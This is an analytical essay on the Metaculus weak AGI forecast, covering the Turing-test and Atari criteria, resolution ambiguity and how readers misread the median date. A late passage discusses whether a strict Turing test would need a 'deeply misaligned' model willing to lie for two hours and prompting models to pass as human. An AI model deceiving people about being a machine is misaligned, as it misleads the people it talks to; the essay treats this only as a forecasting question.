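Some of the delay would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. At the end of August 2025, Anthony's question page showed a 25% chance of weak AGI by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If a forecaster with exactly these views saw 9 January pass without a qualifying system, their new median would divide the remaining 75% in half. It would fall where the old forecast reached 62.5%, somewhere in the second half of 2028. The actual median in February 2026 was February 2028, so the passage of time is more than enough to explain the change since August. However, under the dating rule a system announced before January could still turn out to qualify, so forecasters did not have to rule out the whole 25%.

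The passage of time alone hardly affects the forecast for question 5121, since in October 2025 forecasters put only a quarter of the probability before October 2028. But its median also rose by two years in the year to February 2026, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The Loebner wording cannot explain that rise. Forecasters had probably become more cautious about AI in general, which may have affected the weak AGI question too.

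The Loebner sentence has not changed since 2020, so it could have moved the forecast date only if people started to read it differently or give it more weight, which is plausible. When the median was thirty years away, it hardly mattered whether a test lasted five minutes or 25. Once models could do the exam and the language benchmark, more of the remaining doubt was about the Turing test, the game and the need for a single system. But there is little direct evidence that forecasters changed their dates because of the Turing test. The removal of the SAT training limit should have moved the date earlier, if forecasters noticed it.

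Both medians fell after June 2026, the weak AGI one by almost ten months and the other by 27, which suggests a common cause such as better models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, but the latest figures may be from before the launch, so they may not reflect it. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. That is a much weaker claim than saying Astra can meet the weak AGI question's four criteria.

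### Three dates in one forecast

A forecaster who gives a single date has to estimate when a capable system will exist, when somebody will run a suitable test, and when somebody will rule on the result. These events could be years apart. In 2027, a company might have a model that could pass but no reason to make it imitate a person. A university might test a later version in 2029, and the panel might then spend months arguing about the judges.

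The panel decides which test counts, and therefore which system was first, although the date of its ruling is not the answer to the question. So even a forecaster who expects a capable model next year has to guess whether anyone will test it or vouch for it, and how strict the panel will be.

A market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, shows how far apart capability and recognition can be. The creator of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, Victor Li, opened it when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. A trader asked what would happen if nobody tried the Loebner test and experts disagreed about whether a system would pass. Li answered that he would resolve the market to "yes" if he thought the system was weak AGI and most industry experts agreed. He basically expected that there would be one, he added, but he was betting on "no" because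 he doubted the experts would recognise it. (It is a little awkward that he was also the person who would decide the market.)

Metaculus does not score forecasts on a question it resolves as ambiguous, so forecasters have no reason to allow for that outcome. Someone who thinks a strict reading would lead to an ambiguous resolution and a loose one would produce a date should forecast as if the loose reading were certain. The published date would then be earlier than when that person actually expects a system to meet the criteria.

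### An invented example

Suppose that everyone agrees about the future of AI and disagrees only about how to read the Loebner sentence. On a loose reading, which accepts any reasonable Turing test, the question is equally likely to resolve on any date from 2027 through 2029. On a strict reading, which requires something like the 2018 final with expert judges, it is equally likely to resolve on any date from 2030 through 2039. These dates are made up.

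If the two readings are equally likely, half of the probability falls before the end of 2029, so the median is the end of 2029. If the strict reading instead has a 60% chance, only 40% of the probability falls before then. The strict reading then adds 6 percentage points a year, so the total takes another year and eight months to reach 50%, which puts the median at about September 2031.

| Chance of the strict reading | Median date |
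|---|---|
| 0% | Mid-2028 |
| 40% | Mid-2029 |
| 50% | End of 2029 |
| 60% | About September 2031 |
| 100% | End of 2034 |

Raising the probability of the strict reading from 50% to 60% moves the median twenty months later, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. A journalist seeing this change would probably write that forecasters had become more pessimistic. If Metaculus then announced that the loose reading was correct, the median would immediately move more than three years earlier.

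The real forecast is also wide. In Metaculus's latest listing, the middle half runs from September 2026 to November 2029. Part of this spread may come from disagreement about how to read the criteria, but uncertainty about AI would produce a similar spread, and Metaculus does not ask forecasters which reading they use.

### The Atari criterion

People have also argued about the game criterion, but a full recording of a run could settle most of those arguments. In September 2026 Joey Krug, an investor who co-founded the prediction market Augur, showed GPT-6 Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge through level 3, with frequent pauses. Krug doubted that this met the question's fine print.

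He had reason to, since finishing a level does not prove that Astra explored all 24 rooms. The pauses matter less, because the 100-hour limit seems to count game time rather than real time. Astra's training data may also have included descriptions of the game, which would make it debatable whether Astra learned the game from the screen. It is unclear whether the question's author has ruled on any of these issues.

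*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* makes a more ambitious claim about an earlier OpenAI product, the web-browsing agent Operator. Operator could not see well enough to play the original game, so the author used another AI model to build a simple platform game for it. Operator got stuck on a ladder because it could not tell that it was climbing, and finished only after the author explained this. The author concluded that the Atari criterion was "satisfied per its original intention", while accepting that the real game was far beyond Operator.

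This argument is easy to reject because the criterion names Montezuma's Revenge. It would be stronger if the criterion were worded to require a game "of the type" of Montezuma's Revenge, as the Turing test criterion is with the Loebner Prize. The article also gives the length of the Turing test as two hours, which is the rule in question 5121.

### How other questions define the test

In the wording that Longterm Wiki copied in March 2026, question 5121 requires a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can send text, images and audio files. The organisers must tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. One success in this test or a "sufficiently similar" one is enough, as long as Metaculus's administrators think the test is well designed. This wording settles most of what the Loebner sentence leaves open, including what "reliably" means, though it is strange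 to call a single pass reliable. It does not specify the number of judges or a pass mark, so a weak program might still pass by luck, as in the Loebner contest.

Under the question's three other criteria, the system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari when connected to suitable robotic equipment, average 90% on a large set of questions from many subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies what is presumably an older version, which also required at least 75% in every subject. The March 2026 text has no such minimum, so someone seems to have relaxed this question as well.

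The Ferrari criterion relies on an outside source, as the Loebner sentence does, but its link now goes to an archived copy of the publisher's assembly guides from January 2025, which will remain available if the publisher removes the originals. Metaculus could also link to an archived page with the Loebner rules, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* already does.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), question 11861, is about the test alone and defines the terms in its title. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours with the judges. "Informed" means that all the judges and confederates have expert knowledge of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" also applies to the confederates, who must try their best to show that they are human. Somebody has to hold the test and publish a credible report, so a developer's statement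 that a system would pass is not enough.

To pass, the AI must seem more human than at least 20% of the confederates to at least half the judges. With five confederates, at least half the judges must wrongly pick a person as the most likely machine. The conditions are much tougher than in the Loebner contest, but the pass mark is easier for a perfect imitator to reach. A judge who can only guess between one machine and five people will pick a person five times out of six. With four independent judges, a perfect imitator would pass about 98% of the time, compared with 69% under the Loebner rule of two judges out of four.

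The best-known test of this kind has not taken place yet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, on the website Long Bets, that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. Judges will interview the computer and several people by text for hours, and the people will try to prove that they are human. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asks Metaculus forecasters about the outcome. In October 2025 they gave the computer an 85% chance of passing.

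At the time, the median for question 11861 was 10 May 2029, almost nineteen months later than the median for weak AGI, even though a weakly general system has to pass a Turing test and do three other things. The two forecasts are consistent if people think the Loebner criterion is easier to meet than a long test with expert judges. This is some of the best evidence of how forecasters read the criterion, but it is not strong. Only 175 people had forecast on question 11861, compared with about 1,700 on the weak AGI question, and the need for an actual test could account for part of the gap.

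### Who would run a strict test?

A detailed definition makes a result easier to judge but the test harder to organise. Two hours with every judge, experts on both sides and a published report take money and planning, and nobody has held such a test every year since the Loebner contest ended. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on when an AI could pass a high-quality Turing test, one trader sold their shares for this reason. They also thought that somebody would have to build a "deeply misaligned" model, because the leading companies train theirs not to appear human. They believed this could delay an answer by years, regardless of what the models could do.

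Another trader thought Long Bets was committed to organising a test in 2029 at the latest, which would solve the problem for that bet. A different trader pointed out that Kurzweil or Kapor might concede without a test. For instance, Kapor could decide that AI was clearly good enough even if no company had built a model willing to lie for two hours. But a concession would not settle question 11861, which needs a real test.

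The worry about training also seems exaggerated. Jones and Bergen used only written instructions to get GPT-4.5 to pass as human in most of their short games. A two-hour test would give judges many more chances to trigger a refusal, but a refusal alone wouldn't reveal a machine, since most people would also decline to explain how to make a chemical weapon if they knew how. The model has to refuse the way a person would, and developers could probably train it to do that without making it dangerous in other ways.

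A deeper objection to using the test is that a pass may not coincide with AI's economic effects. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group of successful forecasters, argued that people might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after AI had transformed the economy. An AI could also pass and have little economic effect, because of regulation or cost. A trader on Manifold replied to a similar point that Turing's test is meant to be unfair to the machine, so that a pass leaves no room for doubt. This is a good reason to treat a pass as evidence of intelligence, but it does not help someone who wants to know when AI will start to replace workers, since an AI might not pass until years after that.

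### What readers take from the date

Forecasters have complained for years that people read the headline and ignore the criteria. Some suspect that other forecasters also ignore the criteria and enter their own guess about AGI. Others reply, correctly, that members of a forecasting site ought to read the question, but this does not show that they do.

A 2021 Astral Codex Ten post described the four tasks accurately and noted that they were easier than being "fully human level intelligent". A few paragraphs later, it dropped this qualification and said that users had "predicted AGI by 2036".

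Question 5121 has the same problem. 80,000 Hours considers its definition too strict, because it includes robotics, which lags behind other AI, but also too loose, because it includes no long projects or original scientific ideas. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether the market's creator will be comfortable calling the system that resolves question 5121 AGI. Traders gave "too weak" a 76% chance, though they had bet very little.

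The weak AGI date also matters for other forecasts. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks how long the first superintelligent AI will take to follow. The median was 32.6 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months in the latest listing. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Metaculus, 2020) asks the same about a superintelligent "oracle", roughly a system that answers questions, and has had a median of 19.1 months. Metaculus also gives a forecast of 1.3 years for the time from the silver Turing test to AGI.

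All of these need a starting date. If the panel cannot decide whether weak AGI arrived in March or August, that date is uncertain by five months, more than a sixth of the 28.1-month forecast. The choice of test could shift the date much further. In the invented example, the median date for weak AGI is mid-2028 on the loose reading and the end of 2034 on the strict one. If superintelligence arrived in 2031, it would come about three years after the first date but more than three years before the second.
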